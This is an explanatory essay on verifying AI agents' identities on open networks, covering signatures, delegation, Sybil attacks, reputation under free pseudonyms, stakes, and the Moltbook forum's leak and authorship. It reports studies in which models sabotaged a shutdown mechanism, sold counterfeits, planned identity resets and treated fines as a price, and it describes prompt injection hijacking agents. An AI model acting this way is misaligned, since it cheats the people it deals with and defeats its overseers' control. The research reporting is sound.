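# Identity verification for autonomous AI agents on open networks and its cost

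## What is being verified when an AI agent is identified

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as browsing, paying or sending messages. Agents now shop, post and trade on networks that anyone may join, and those who deal with them often cannot tell which agent they are dealing with, who runs it or whom it serves. Identity verification is the set of techniques for establishing these facts. Most of the techniques come from older work on identifying website users and network servers. They fit agents imperfectly because an agent makes choices as it acts, much as a person does, but anyone who holds its files can copy it.

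Suppose that an agent arrives at a shop's website to buy a pair of running shoes. A company, the agent's operator, runs the software. A customer, its principal, wants the shoes. The shop is the verifier, the party that must decide whether to believe an identity claim, and it might want to know any of these:

- the model, meaning the trained AI system that produces the agent's decisions
- the running instance, since thousands of copies of the same agent may be at work and only one of them is filling this basket
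- the operator
- the principal
- the permission that the principal gave, say one pair, at most $120, delivered to the home address

What the shop needs to know depends on what it is worried about. If it fears a disputed payment, it needs to know about the principal and the permission. If agents are overloading its servers, it needs to know which operator to complain to. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, adds that some shops have a commercial motive, because agents that compare prices and buy without seeing an advertisement threaten their business. She also points out that for some of these purposes a service may not need to identify the agent.

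Amazon has been in a dispute with the AI company Perplexity since 2025 over one item on the list, the operator. Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional agent called the Assistant. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products had no permission to use the store. Perplexity declined to send a distinctive user-agent string, the line of text that identifies a program to a website, which Amazon could have used to recognise and block the Assistant. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return navigation instructions, while the user's own browser makes every request to Amazon. Amazon therefore had good evidence of who the principal was, from the account in use, but none of who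 the operator was.

On 4 August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted an injunction against the Assistant, holding that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers under the federal anti-hacking statute. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left that ruling in place in September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon has since returned to court, alleging that Perplexity told the judges something that evidence from its own servers contradicted, and has also blocked Meta's Muse from its store.

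### Authentication, authorization and delegation

Authentication is checking that a party is who it says it is. The agent presents a credential, which is data used to prove an identity or an attribute, and the shop checks it. Authorization is deciding what an authenticated party may do. For example, the shop might let this operator's agents browse and buy but not write reviews. Delegation is the principal's grant of limited authority to the agent, recorded so that both principal and agent remain visible.

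An agent's software, its authority to act, and the source of that authority are separate things to verify. Flanagan observes that a shop that knows which software is making a request still knows very little about whether to allow it. A shop can also confirm that an agent has authority to act without learning who gave it. The customer's permission is also separate from the shop's. According to the JOLT Digest, the trial court that first ruled for Amazon relied on this distinction, since users had consented to the Assistant but Amazon had revoked its own permission.

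The easy way to give an agent authority is to hand it the customer's password or login token, but the shop's records then identify only the customer and don't show whether the customer or the agent chose a purchase. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes a cleaner alternative. The agent presents its own credential together with the customer's token, and the login service issues a new token that names the customer in one field and the agent in another.

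Their survey, published in April 2026, covers about eighty standards, regulations, products and papers, and it finds that this single step works reasonably well. Problems start when agents delegate to other agents. If the shopping agent passes the price comparison to a second agent, which calls a third to pay, each handover should narrow the permission. No deployed protocol lets the shop prove which human authorised which action at the third or fourth handover.

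A detailed record of delegation also reduces the customer's privacy. Flanagan imagines a traveller whose agent looks for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a set price and arrives in time for a job interview that the traveller's employer does not know about. The agent's instructions include all these details, while an ordinary browsing history would show only visits to some airline sites. No single company in the transaction needs all the details.

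### What a digital signature proves

Nearly every scheme for identifying agents uses digital signatures. The operator's software generates two linked numbers, a private key *sk* and a public key *pk*, chosen so that working out *sk* from *pk* would take too long to be practical. The operator keeps *sk* secret and publishes *pk*. To sign a message *m*, such as an order for one pair of shoes in size 42, the agent computes σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*). The shop then runs Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ), which succeeds only if σ was made from exactly that message with the matching private key.

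A valid signature proves that a holder of the private key signed these exact bytes, but not who the holder is. To establish that, the shop needs a certificate, a second signature in which a party it already trusts vouches that the key belongs to the named operator. Without one, the name is only a claim. Otsuka and colleagues give the example of Agent Cards, the documents agents use to advertise their name and skills under Google's A2A protocol. An operator may sign its card, but no third party attests to the contents, and a malicious operator can publish any card it likes.

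A signature also doesn't prove that the request is new, since an eavesdropper could record a signed order and send it again. Designers try to prevent this by having the agent sign a timestamp and a random one-time number along with each request. Copied keys are harder to deal with, because two machines that hold the same private key both produce valid signatures, and the shop cannot tell them apart.

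Identity verification does not check what an agent intends. Text hidden in a product page may redirect an agent that reads it, an attack known as prompt injection, and the agent will still sign its requests correctly while serving the attacker. The survey by Otsuka and colleagues centres on this problem and finds that current methods authenticate the container, such as a token or certificate, but not the model, instructions or intent inside it. Its conclusion that the identity systems built for humans "have collapsed" is too strong, because it also rates one standard for identifying running software as ready for production and reports that the payments company Block already uses it. Passports do not prove their bearers' intentions either, but people rely on them, largely because the bearer has a good deal to lose.

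### What ties a person, or an agent, to an identity

A person has one body, which nobody can duplicate and which stays recognisable for decades. States link birth certificates and passports to that body and punish people who forge them. A contract binds the person who signs it, and a court can take their wages or house if they break it. A good reputation takes years to build, and someone who loses it cannot easily start again as somebody else.

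An AI agent has no body, and its operator can run the same model under the same credential in hundreds of processes at once. Secure hardware can tie a credential to one protected area of one machine, which makes copying harder, though Otsuka and colleagues note that an attacker can replicate the arrangement across machines. A restart may wipe the agent's working memory, and the operator can replace the underlying model while keeping the name. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) compares this to the ship of Theseus, whose planks were replaced one by one. There is no settled rule for when such changes produce a new agent. A shop that sees two years of good conduct under one name may therefore be looking at the record of a model that the operator has since replaced.

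An agent has no legal personhood and owns nothing that a court can seize, so it relies on its operator or principal to hold a certificate, accept a shop's terms and pay damages. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) outlines a technical version of this arrangement, in which an agent uses a sub-key derived from the key of its human or corporate owner. Without such a link, an agent's controller can drop its name and replace it at relatively low cost, according to *Tempting the Agent* (2026). If agents inherit their creators' reputation, making new agents is a less effective way to escape a bad one.

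How much this matters is disputed. One view, which Arbel and colleagues have developed furthest, is that agents lack the incentives on which identity rests. They distinguish "thin" identity, which traces each of an AI's actions to a human, from "thick" identity, which treats the agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals that the law can target. They want both, because the humans may be abroad, dead, penniless or impossible to find, and even a careful principal cannot foresee every decision an agent makes. They argue that if a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage, a legal system that could reach only Walmart would be perverse.

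Agents respond to incentives, so on this argument sanctions could work on them, provided the sanctions affect whoever they are meant to deter. In the paper's example, Anna and Betty are identical twins. If Anna always takes the blame, nothing deters Betty. If the twins care only that one of them prospers, Anna will happily confess to everything Betty does.

There is little evidence on whether copies of an AI model care about one another or only about themselves. Arbel and colleagues cite shutdown tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt told them that theirs was the only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. They may be right, but behaviour that changes with a sentence in the prompt seems an unreliable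 basis for deterrence.

The opposing view is that incentives need only reach the people behind the agent. The legal scholar Jack Balkin, whom Arbel and colleagues quote for contrast, holds that the key question for law is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when machines cause harm. A delivery van's number plate works because it identifies an owner who responds to incentives, even though the van does not. The Ninth Circuit treated the Assistant similarly, calling it "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" in a passage that McCarthy (2026) reproduces in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The judges confined their holding to the anti-hacking law and the facts before them.

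Balkin's view is mostly sufficient for the shop selling shoes, which needs someone to bear the loss and doesn't need the agent to feel remorse. But the number plate depends on a state that issues it and punishes forgers, and nothing on the public web does this for agents by default. Arbel and colleagues point out that everyone who makes or uses an agent risks liability and would, other things equal, prefer its actions to be hard to trace. Incentives on humans are therefore enough only where something secures the link between the agent and the human.

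### Four deceptions

An agent can pose as the agent of a known operator. A scraper has good reason to do this, because shops that block unknown software may admit a famous company's agent. If the shop relies on the user-agent string, the scraper only has to change one line of text. Cryptographic signatures prevent this impersonation as long as the shop has the operator's real public key and the operator has kept its private key safe.

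An attacker who uses a principal's stolen authority presents a real credential. The attacker may have stolen the principal's token or taken control of the agent through prompt injection. Every signature check succeeds if the agent has been taken over, or if the attacker stole both the token and its key. The scope of the permission limits the damage, so an attacker gains little from one that only allows spending $120 on shoes before Friday.

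Both of these are impersonation, which means acting under someone else's identity. In a Sybil attack, one party creates multiple identities to pose as many parties, and it doesn't need to steal anything. If the shop offers a discount to each new customer, or ranks its shoes by customer reviews, one person with a thousand agents, each with its own genuine key, can collect a thousand discounts or write a thousand reviews. People have always been able to do this by recruiting accomplices, but as Otsuka and colleagues remark, with agents the attacker needs only computing power.

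Finally, a human may pose as an agent, or an agent as a human. Amazon's complaint against Perplexity alleged that Comet did not disclose when its agent was shopping for a person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026). A person has reason to pose as an agent where agents get better terms or where an audience has come to watch agents. Keys help little here because a person can sign typed messages with an agent's key, and an agent can sign with a person's.

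### Douceur's result, and two kinds of network

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines whether computers that know nothing of one another in advance can show that they are distinct. Douceur had in mind peer-to-peer systems that store copies of a file on several strangers' machines, which gains nothing if the strangers are all one machine. He concluded that one party can always pose as many, in a Sybil attack, unless a logically central, trusted authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different party. The only exceptions require conditions that no large system can meet.

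The underlying model favors the defenders by assuming that every message from an honest participant arrives within a bounded time, nobody can flood the network, and nobody can break the cryptography. A participant can use a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of its public key as an identity that others cannot forge and that persists across exchanges. But a single machine can generate any number of keys, so the problem is to tell whether two keys belong to two different parties.

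One approach is to set a task that a single machine could not do for two identities at once. The verifier sends each newcomer a random number *y* and asks for values *x* and *z* such that the hash of *x*, *y* and *z* joined together ends in *n* zero bits. Finding them takes a number of attempts proportional to 2ⁿ⁻¹, but checking them takes only one hash. Douceur shows that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant the system must admit can present ρ identities, rounded down. If a cheap phone can pass the test, a machine a thousand times as powerful can pass it as a thousand identities. If the verifier does not test everyone at the same moment, the attacker can present any number of identities by finishing one puzzle and reusing the machine for the next.

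The other approach is to accept newcomers for whom *q* existing members vouch. Attackers who number at least *q*, or have enough resources to pass for that many, can vouch for an unlimited number of fake identities. If the |C| honest members test identities at different times, even a lone attacker with minimal resources can obtain |C|/*q* identities, rounded down. With 10,000 honest members and 100 vouchers required, that is 100 identities, so a system built to survive a third of its identities being bad would survive only one bad participant in 300.

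To stop one participant from posing as many without a central authority, a system would need participants with nearly equal resources. Everyone would also have to test all identities at the same time, and each newcomer would need more participants to vouch for it than there are faulty participants in the whole system. Douceur thought these conditions unrealistic for the file-sharing networks of 2002. They look even less realistic for agents, whose operators range from hobbyists with a laptop to companies with data centres.

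The theorem is about counting distinct participants. It does not rule out making each new identity so expensive that the attack is unprofitable, or relying on an implicit authority. Douceur mentions systems that identify machines by internet address and so depend, perhaps without their designers realizing it, on the body that assigns addresses. With AI agents, one operator may legitimately run a thousand instances for a thousand customers. A shop that wants to give one discount per person would therefore have to count the agents' principals, in this case the customers, because proof that each instance is unique would not show how many people the instances represent.

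An open network is one that anyone may join without prior approval, such as the public web or a public blockchain. An enterprise setting is a network in which one organisation issues every identity and can revoke it, so the authority that Douceur argues is needed exists from the start. Many organisations do not use this authority to identify their agents individually. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared keys and so cannot tell their own agents apart.

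A verifier on an open network can rely partly on outside authorities by requiring a certificate, payment card or telephone number, but honest parties bear part of the burden. Otsuka and colleagues warn that refusing every agent without strong credentials sorts agents by their operators' resources more than by their trustworthiness. Such a rule excludes a hobbyist's harmless agent but not the agent of a fraudster who can afford the credentials.

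## When reputation can discipline an agent that can change its name

A shop that doesn't ask unfamiliar agents for credentials can still judge them by their past behavior. If an agent has made five hundred purchases under one name without a disputed payment, its operator has a reason to keep that record clean, because a good record brings better treatment. This works without a court and without anyone knowing who the operator is. But an agent with a bad record can drop its name and return under a new one, which is called an identity reset. The shop then cannot tell it from an honest newcomer.

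People were changing their names to escape bad reputations long before AI agents did. Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied the problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, when auction sites and support forums had begun to let anyone register a new name in a few keystrokes. One of their examples is a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the group found out and expelled her, she joined one for survivors of sexual abuse, and then another.

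### Newcomers pay their dues

Friedman and Resnick model a large population of players who are paired at random each round to play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do well by cooperating but each does better by cheating. Two cooperators get 1 point each. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 points, and the cooperator loses 1. Two cheats get nothing. Each round, a fraction α of the players leaves for good and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the full history of any name, but a new name is free, and a renamed player looks exactly like a newcomer.

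If names were permanent, a mild rule would be enough to deter cheating: cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rule in the previous round. A cheater would gain 1 extra point now and lose 2 in the next round. With free names the rule fails, because the cheater can take the extra point and change its name, and others will cooperate with it again.

Under a much harsher rule, everyone cooperates until any player cheats, and from then on everyone cheats forever. In theory this prevents cheating, because players can't escape the punishment by changing their names. But a single malicious player or accidental error would end cooperation for the whole population, so Friedman and Resnick looked for arrangements that survive a small rate of errors.

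The one they found is that newcomers "pay their dues". When a veteran in good standing meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran may cheat. Veterans don't have to do this every time, only often enough to make a fresh start unattractive. Suppose they do it with probability *q*. A player who cheats out of turn gains 1 point today and, with probability 1 − α, is still in the game next round under a new name. There the cheat meets a veteran with probability of about 1 − α and, if dues are payable, gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. Otherwise the opponent is another newcomer, and the cheat loses only the 1 extra point that a veteran could have taken from that newcomer. The expected loss is (1 − α)·*q*·[2(1 − α) + α], which cancels the gain of 1 when

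*q* = 1 / [(1 − α)(2 − α)].

If a tenth of the players leave each round (α = 0.1), *q* is about 58%. The average player then gets 1 − α/(2 − α) points a round, or about 0.95, compared with the full point possible with permanent names. Over a whole stay in the game, each player loses roughly half a point on average.

That is a small loss, but Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes (they assume that α is below 0.3). In any stable arrangement, veterans must on average do enough better than newcomers that nobody wants to start again under a new name. The least wasteful way to ensure this is to let veterans take from newcomers, because the veterans then receive part of what the newcomers lose. A trial period with only small trades wastes more. Sparing newcomers after a round without cheating doesn't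 help either, since almost every round in a large population contains some cheating.

Honest newcomers are therefore at a disadvantage when names are free. In real markets of the time, some eBay sellers waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear but shipped at once to buyers whose reputations they could look up. Traders of Magic game cards expected the party without a reputation to send first. An agent with no record should probably expect similar treatment, such as small orders and payment in advance.

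### Charging for names, or issuing one per person

One remedy is to charge a fee for each new name. This doesn't require an authority to judge anyone's conduct, and newcomers who have paid can enjoy full trust from the start. But people differ in how much they mind paying. In Friedman and Resnick's example, rich players mind losing a unit of money only a hundredth as much as poor ones do. To outweigh the single point that a rich player gains by cheating, the fee has to exceed 100 units. A poor player who expects to stay for ten rounds would earn only about 10 points and so would never join. Sharing the fees among existing players doesn't solve this, because those who plan a short stay never get their money back, and others have a reason to stay after they have lost interest.

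In a footnote, Friedman and Resnick mention a variant in which the player posts a bond and forfeits it for misconduct. They preferred plain fees because a bond requires a central authority to decide what counts as misconduct, and Internet users often distrusted such authorities. Bonds have since come back into use and are now called stakes.

Friedman and Resnick's other remedy is a name that an intermediary issues only once to each person in an "arena", such as one auction site. Players may still use ordinary names, but others treat them badly if they do, so honest players take the special one. This restores full cooperation without imposing dues or a fee on newcomers. The special name need not reveal who holds it. Friedman and Resnick compare the cryptography to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The intermediary checks the applicant's identity and signs the outside, and the carbon paper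 copies the signature onto a letter inside, which the intermediary never reads.

This brings back the central authority that Douceur found necessary, since someone has to check that nobody applies twice. People can also get a second name by borrowing a friend's identity. Someone must also decide how wide an arena should be. If it covers many sites, a cheat's bad reputation applies on all of them, but observers can also connect activities that an honest person wants to keep apart. Friedman and Resnick give the example of a trader who sells both sex toys and children's toys.

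Proof-of-personhood credentials, which are now in use, apply the same idea, but the name belongs to a person. The credential therefore disciplines an agent only if a person stakes their one name on what the agent does. Someone who runs a hundred agents has to let them all share one reputation.

### What a good reputation lets an agent steal

In Friedman and Resnick's game, each extra act of cheating gains a player one point, however good the player's record is. In most markets, though, a seller with a better record handles more money. *Tempting the Agent*, by Federico Gatta, Manuel Naviglio and Francesco Tarantelli, examines the consequences of this in a model where an agent sells a service and customers entrust money to it.

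The agent has a reputation score *F* and a track record *M*, both between 0 and 1. *M* measures how much evidence supports the score, with recent evidence counting most. *F* and *M* determine *v*(*F*, *M*), the volume of business that customers entrust to the agent in one period. Volume rises with both and is zero if either is zero, so an agent with a perfect score but no track record gets no business. In each period the agent either works honestly for a fee or takes what it can from customers and starts again under a new name.

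The last column of this table gives invented values for a worked example. They are illustrative and do not come from the paper.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | volume that customers entrust to the agent in one period | $10,000 |
| θ | share of the volume that the agent can take by cheating | 0.5 |
| *f* | fee for honest work, as a share of the volume | 0.05 |
| κR | reset cost: what the agent pays to get back into business after cheating | $1 |
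| κS | stake: a deposit, as a share of the volume, that the agent loses if it cheats | none at first |
| *a* | opportunity cost: what each staked dollar could have earned elsewhere in the period | 0.02 |

An honest agent earns its fee, less what the staked money could have earned elsewhere: *f*·*v* − *a*·κS·*v*. A cheat takes θ·*v*, loses the stake κS·*v* (the loss is called slashing) and pays κR to return. Subtracting the honest income from the cheat's income shows that cheating pays better in that period if

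[θ − *f* − κS(1 − *a*)]·*v* − κR > 0.

This leaves out the cost of doing the work well, which would make cheating slightly more attractive.

The bracketed term multiplies the volume, while the reset cost is fixed. If the bracketed term is positive, every improvement in the agent's reputation increases what it can gain by cheating. A reset cost that deters a beginner may not deter an agent that handles large sums.

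With the values in the table and no stake, cheating brings (0.5 − 0.05) × $10,000 − $1 = $4,499 more than honest work. The $1 reset cost deters only an agent that handles less than about $2.22. A new name would have to cost $4,500 to remove the gain without a stake. If the reset cost stays at $1, the agent has to deposit (0.45 − 0.0001) / 0.98 of the volume, which is about 46%, or $4,590. An honest agent gets this deposit back but forgoes about $92 in earnings on it, out of a fee of $500.

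Reducing what the agent can take may be cheaper. Suppose that a third party holds most of each payment until the customer has received the service, so that θ falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The gain from cheating drops to $499, and a stake of about 5% removes it at a cost of roughly $10. Gatta and colleagues describe a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, ERC-8183, that works this way. The customer pays into escrow, and an evaluator decides whether to pay the agent or refund the customer, so the customer has to trust the evaluator.

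### What future income changes

The test above covers only a single period. An honest agent also keeps its name and goes on earning, so the test overstates the temptation to cheat for an operator who plans to stay. Gatta and colleagues account for future periods with a discount factor β, the value today of a dollar that arrives next period. At each point the agent compares two totals. One is this period's honest income plus β times the value of the reputation that honest work leads to. The other is the proceeds of cheating plus β times the value of the damaged or new reputation that follows.

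In the limiting case where ratings move a reputation very slowly, an honest agent without a stake earns *f*·*v* in every period, and the whole stream is worth *f*·*v* / (1 − β). In the example, if β is 0.95, the stream is worth $10,000, twice the $5,000 that the agent could steal. If β is 0.8, the stream is worth only $2,500, so the agent gains much more by stealing.

A better reputation makes cheating more tempting if θ(1 − β) is greater than *f*, and less tempting if it is smaller. In the example, the two are equal at β = 0.9. Customers are therefore right to seek out the most trusted agent if its operator values future business highly enough. Otherwise, they are choosing the agent with the most to gain from cheating them.

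How much business a cheat can get under a new name also matters. Suppose again that β = 0.95, and that a new name attracts $100 of business a period. An agent that steals the $5,000, then keeps robbing its few new customers and renaming itself for $1 each time, collects about $5,930 in present value, well short of the $10,000 from honesty. If a new name attracts $1,000 a period, the total is about $14,480, more than honesty earns. The break-even point is near $530 a period. A market that immediately gives newcomers plenty of business therefore makes reputation less effective at disciplining everyone else, which is close to what Friedman and Resnick proved about dues.

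An operator who is about to leave has no future income to protect. Friedman and Resnick avoid this problem by assuming that players never know when they will leave. Sellers on eBay evidently do know, since Cabral and Hortaçsu found that negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left (cited in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026).

The formulas become unreliable when reputations move faster, so Gatta and colleagues solved the full problem by computer. They divided reputation and track record into 300 steps each and measured the share of combinations in which cheating was the agent's best choice. Larger stakes and a higher β generally reduced that share. In one case with slow-moving reputations, β = 0.9 and *a* = 0.03, they raised the stake in steps from nothing to 30% of volume, and eventually cheating was not the best choice for any combination.

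They also compared forcing a cheating agent to start again under a new name with letting it carry on under its old name with a lower score. The forced restart generally deterred cheating better, because an agent that keeps its old name also keeps its long track record, and with it some of its customers. Making names permanent therefore achieves little if customers quickly forgive or overlook past cheating.

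These results assume a reset cost equal to 5% of the largest possible volume. For an agent that handles $10,000, that would be $500, whereas the worked example uses $1. Where a new name costs only $1, cheating would presumably be profitable in more cases than Gatta and colleagues found.

Their analysis also shows two ways stakes can do harm. First, an honest agent bears the opportunity cost of its stake in every period, while a cheat loses the stake once. If *a* is greater than 1 − β, the lifetime cost of keeping the stake exceeds the stake, and a larger stake can make a well-established agent more tempted to cheat. In the slow-moving case, this never turns an honest agent into a cheat as long as *a* is smaller than the fee rate. Beyond that limit, a larger stake could lead to the cheating it is meant to deter. Second, stakes can lower quality, because they make each additional customer less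 profitable and so give an honest agent less reason to work hard for good ratings. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that still deters cheating.

### Whether anyone notices

Friedman and Resnick give their players a complete public history of who did what, and in the model of Gatta and colleagues, a thief loses its stake after every theft. Real misconduct is often harder to detect. A customer may never find out that their agent booked a slightly worse flight in return for a secret commission, and if the customer does complain, someone has to decide who is right.

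Uncertain detection makes stakes much more expensive. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of autonomous agents, sets the stake by dividing the value at risk by the probability of detection and by the share of the stake that the offender loses. It recommends tripling the result because nobody knows the probability of detection precisely. In the worked example, if customers can prove only half of all thefts, the necessary stake doubles to about 92% of volume, and its cost to the honest agent rises from $92 to $184 a period. If they can prove fewer than about 18%, the stake costs more than the $500 fee, and honest work no longer pays.

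Ratings can also be false. Gatta and colleagues mention this as an extension but do not model it. A Sybil attack on the ratings raises both *F* and *M* and lets an agent rebuild its reputation faster after a reset. The true reset cost is then no higher than the price of faking a record, a price researchers have measured on ERC-8004, a public registry of agents.

### Whether the agent responds to money

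Gatta and colleagues describe an agent that weighs gains against losses, but they allow that the decision-maker may be whoever controls the agent. An operator who plans to steal customers' money cares about losing a stake, so the software's own response to that loss makes no difference. Hijacking is a harder case because an attacker who takes control of an agent through prompt injection loses nothing when the market slashes the operator's stake. The prospect of that loss still gives the operator a reason to protect the agent better.

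The remaining agents decide for themselves whether to cheat. Arbel and colleagues think sanctions can deter these agents even if nobody has trained them to respect the law, as long as the penalty actually interferes with the agent's goals and the agent learns of it.

Lei and colleagues found some support for this in a simulated market where OpenAI's GPT-4o played both sellers and buyers. A seller made $4 on an honestly described high-quality product and $6 by passing off a low-quality one as high-quality. When sellers had only their ratings to lose, about 13% of sales were counterfeit (45.8 out of 357 in an average run). The researchers then let sellers back their claims with a deposit that a deceived buyer could collect, set at $8 for a high-quality product. Counterfeits fell to about 3% of sales, and honest trade grew. But when sellers were told that a price war was under way, the deposits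 made little difference.

They also asked the sellers about their plans in the market without deposits. All of the sellers said they intended to cheat towards the end, and 63.4% of the answers showed an intention to escape a bad record by re-entering under a new identity, which nobody had told them to consider. These are stated intentions from five runs with one model that is now old.

Other models respond to penalties differently. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant under a rule that required certified suppliers, which charged nearly twice as much as the others. When the rule was a command with no mention of a fine, Google's Gemini 3 Flash obeyed it every time. It obeyed in only 34% of trials when the instructions mentioned a small and unlikely fine, but in every trial when the fine was large and likely.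 It seems to have treated the small fine as a price worth paying. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash obeyed the command at least 90% of the time whatever the fine.

Each of these percentages comes from at most 25 trials, and the company, not the assistant, would have paid the fines. But the drop for Gemini is too large to attribute to chance. For some models, a small stake may be worse than none. The one-period test cannot predict this, because any penalty in its formula reduces the gain from cheating.

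Some agents ignore penalties. In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), an agent named Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions and carried on regardless. Its profile asked it to create conflict, and it reasoned that a report against it was more conflict. Across the society, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. The paper concludes that deterrence may depend more on what an agent's instructions tell it to want than on what happens to it, and that courts, contracts and liability can still reach the owners.

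On this evidence, a market would be unwise to rely on the agent itself to avoid losing money. A stake is more dependable if the money belongs to the operator, because the operator can change the agent's instructions or switch it off.

### Who pays for the deterrent

If a market has no way to distinguish returning cheats from beginners, it has to charge both the same for a new name. In the worked example, the reset cost that deters the established agent is $4,500. A beginner whom customers trust with $100 a period earns $5 a period in fees and would need 900 periods to recover it.

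A stake burdens a beginner less because it grows with the business. At 46%, the beginner deposits $46, forgoes 92 cents a period and gets the deposit back on leaving. But some operators pay much more for capital than others. If each staked dollar costs an operator 5 cents a period instead of 2, the $10,000 agent needs a stake of about 47%, and keeping it in place costs $237 of the $500 fee. *AgentCity* acknowledges that at the stakes it recommends for real use, only operators with cheap or idle capital can rationally take on high-risk work. Such stakes can exclude honest operators because their capital is expensive.

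## Moltbook and Agents of Chaos: what happened where names were free

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Accounts were free, and one person could register any number of them. Agents were supposed to post, comment and vote while humans only watched. Within days, posts in which agents seemed to found a religion or declare hostility to humanity made news around the world. The site could not verify that agents had written the posts, or how many parties were behind its accounts.

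### Joining the site, and the leak

The programmer Simon Willison wrote that month that a person signed their agent up by sending it a link to an instruction file, which the agent followed. According to a copy of the file on the website Playbooks, the agent submitted a name and a description of itself. Moltbook returned a link for the agent's human and an API key, a secret string that the agent had to include in every later request. The human "claimed" the agent by opening the link and posting a verification message on X. From then on, Moltbook treated any request that contained the key as coming from that agent.

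*Hacking Moltbook*, published by the security firm Wiz in February 2026, describes how these keys leaked. Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code. Within minutes, Wiz's researchers found a key to the site's database in the code that Moltbook sends to every visitor's browser. Such a key is safe to publish if the database has rules about what each visitor may see, but Moltbook had not set any, so anyone could read and change the whole database without logging in.

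The database held the API keys of about 1.5 million agents. An outsider with an agent's key could post and send messages as that agent, and other users had no way to notice. Some of the exposed accounts had very high karma, the site's reputation score, so a thief could take over an established reputation. The database also held 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys to OpenAI accounts.

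Outsiders could also edit agents' existing posts, which Wiz tested by changing a live one. An attacker could have used the same access to plant prompt injections in posts that thousands of agents would read. Wiz first contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. The first fix, at 23:29, protected the agents' keys, but posts remained editable for another 75 minutes. Moltbook fixed the last of the vulnerabilities by 01:00 the next day.

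Digital signatures would have limited the damage, because the site would have needed to store only public keys, which are useless to a thief. But each reader would have had to check the signatures to detect edited posts, because the site would have displayed the altered text.

### How many agents there were

Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. That average is misleading. Fortune (2026) reports that Gal Nagli of Wiz had his own agent register a million accounts, which was possible because the site did not limit the rate of registration. If those accounts are among the 1.5 million, the average for everyone else is about 29.

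Even that is probably too high, because most of the accounts seem to have had no owner. The January version of Moltbook's *Terms of Service* (2026), which survives in a mirror copy, allowed each X account to claim one agent. If the site enforced this, 17,000 owners could have claimed only about 1% of the registered agents. In June 2026, the site's own counter showed only 206,839 human-verified agents out of 2,895,874 registered, or about 7%.

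Wiz concluded that Moltbook was largely "humans operating fleets of bots", but many of the bots may never have done anything. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted about 185,000 active agents in a dataset of more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. This count is a better measure of the site's size than the number of registrations, but it doesn't show how many people or companies ran the agents.

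### Who wrote the posts

When someone posted on Moltbook, the site received only a key and some text, so a request typed by hand was identical to one sent by an agent. A Wired journalist got onto the site by copying the commands meant for agents. There were also many cases in between, since an owner could dictate a post word for word, suggest a topic, or write a personality file and leave the agent alone for a week. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* notes that it can be impossible to tell whether a bot or a human wrote a given post, and that several viral posts were fake.

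Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate autonomous accounts from human-influenced ones by looking at when they posted. Most agents on the site ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes an agent at regular intervals to check for things to do. Li reasoned that an agent left to itself would post at fairly even intervals, and that human prompting would make them less regular. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation of the time between posts (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Li classified accounts with a value below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a value above 1 as human-influenced.

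Li had two weeks of data on 55,932 accounts, but 82% of them had fewer than five posts, too few to classify. Li classified 15.3% of the remaining 9,838 accounts as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. Li also traced six viral themes, such as the religion and the claims of consciousness, to the first accounts that posted about them, and none of those accounts was clearly autonomous.

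Li had no accounts whose authorship was known, so Li used a shutdown as the main check on the method. After the leak, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled every agent's key, so a human had to reconnect each agent. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li infers that the accounts with a human at the keyboard came back first.

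This check is weaker than it looks. Li also found a high share of regular accounts between 3 and 6 February, and attributes it to scheduled agents resuming without human help before the human operators returned. The two explanations contradict each other. The shutdown may also have distorted the measure. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, except for one 44-hour gap among twenty intervals, has a coefficient of variation of about 1.5. It would count as human-influenced unless the calculation leaves out the gap.

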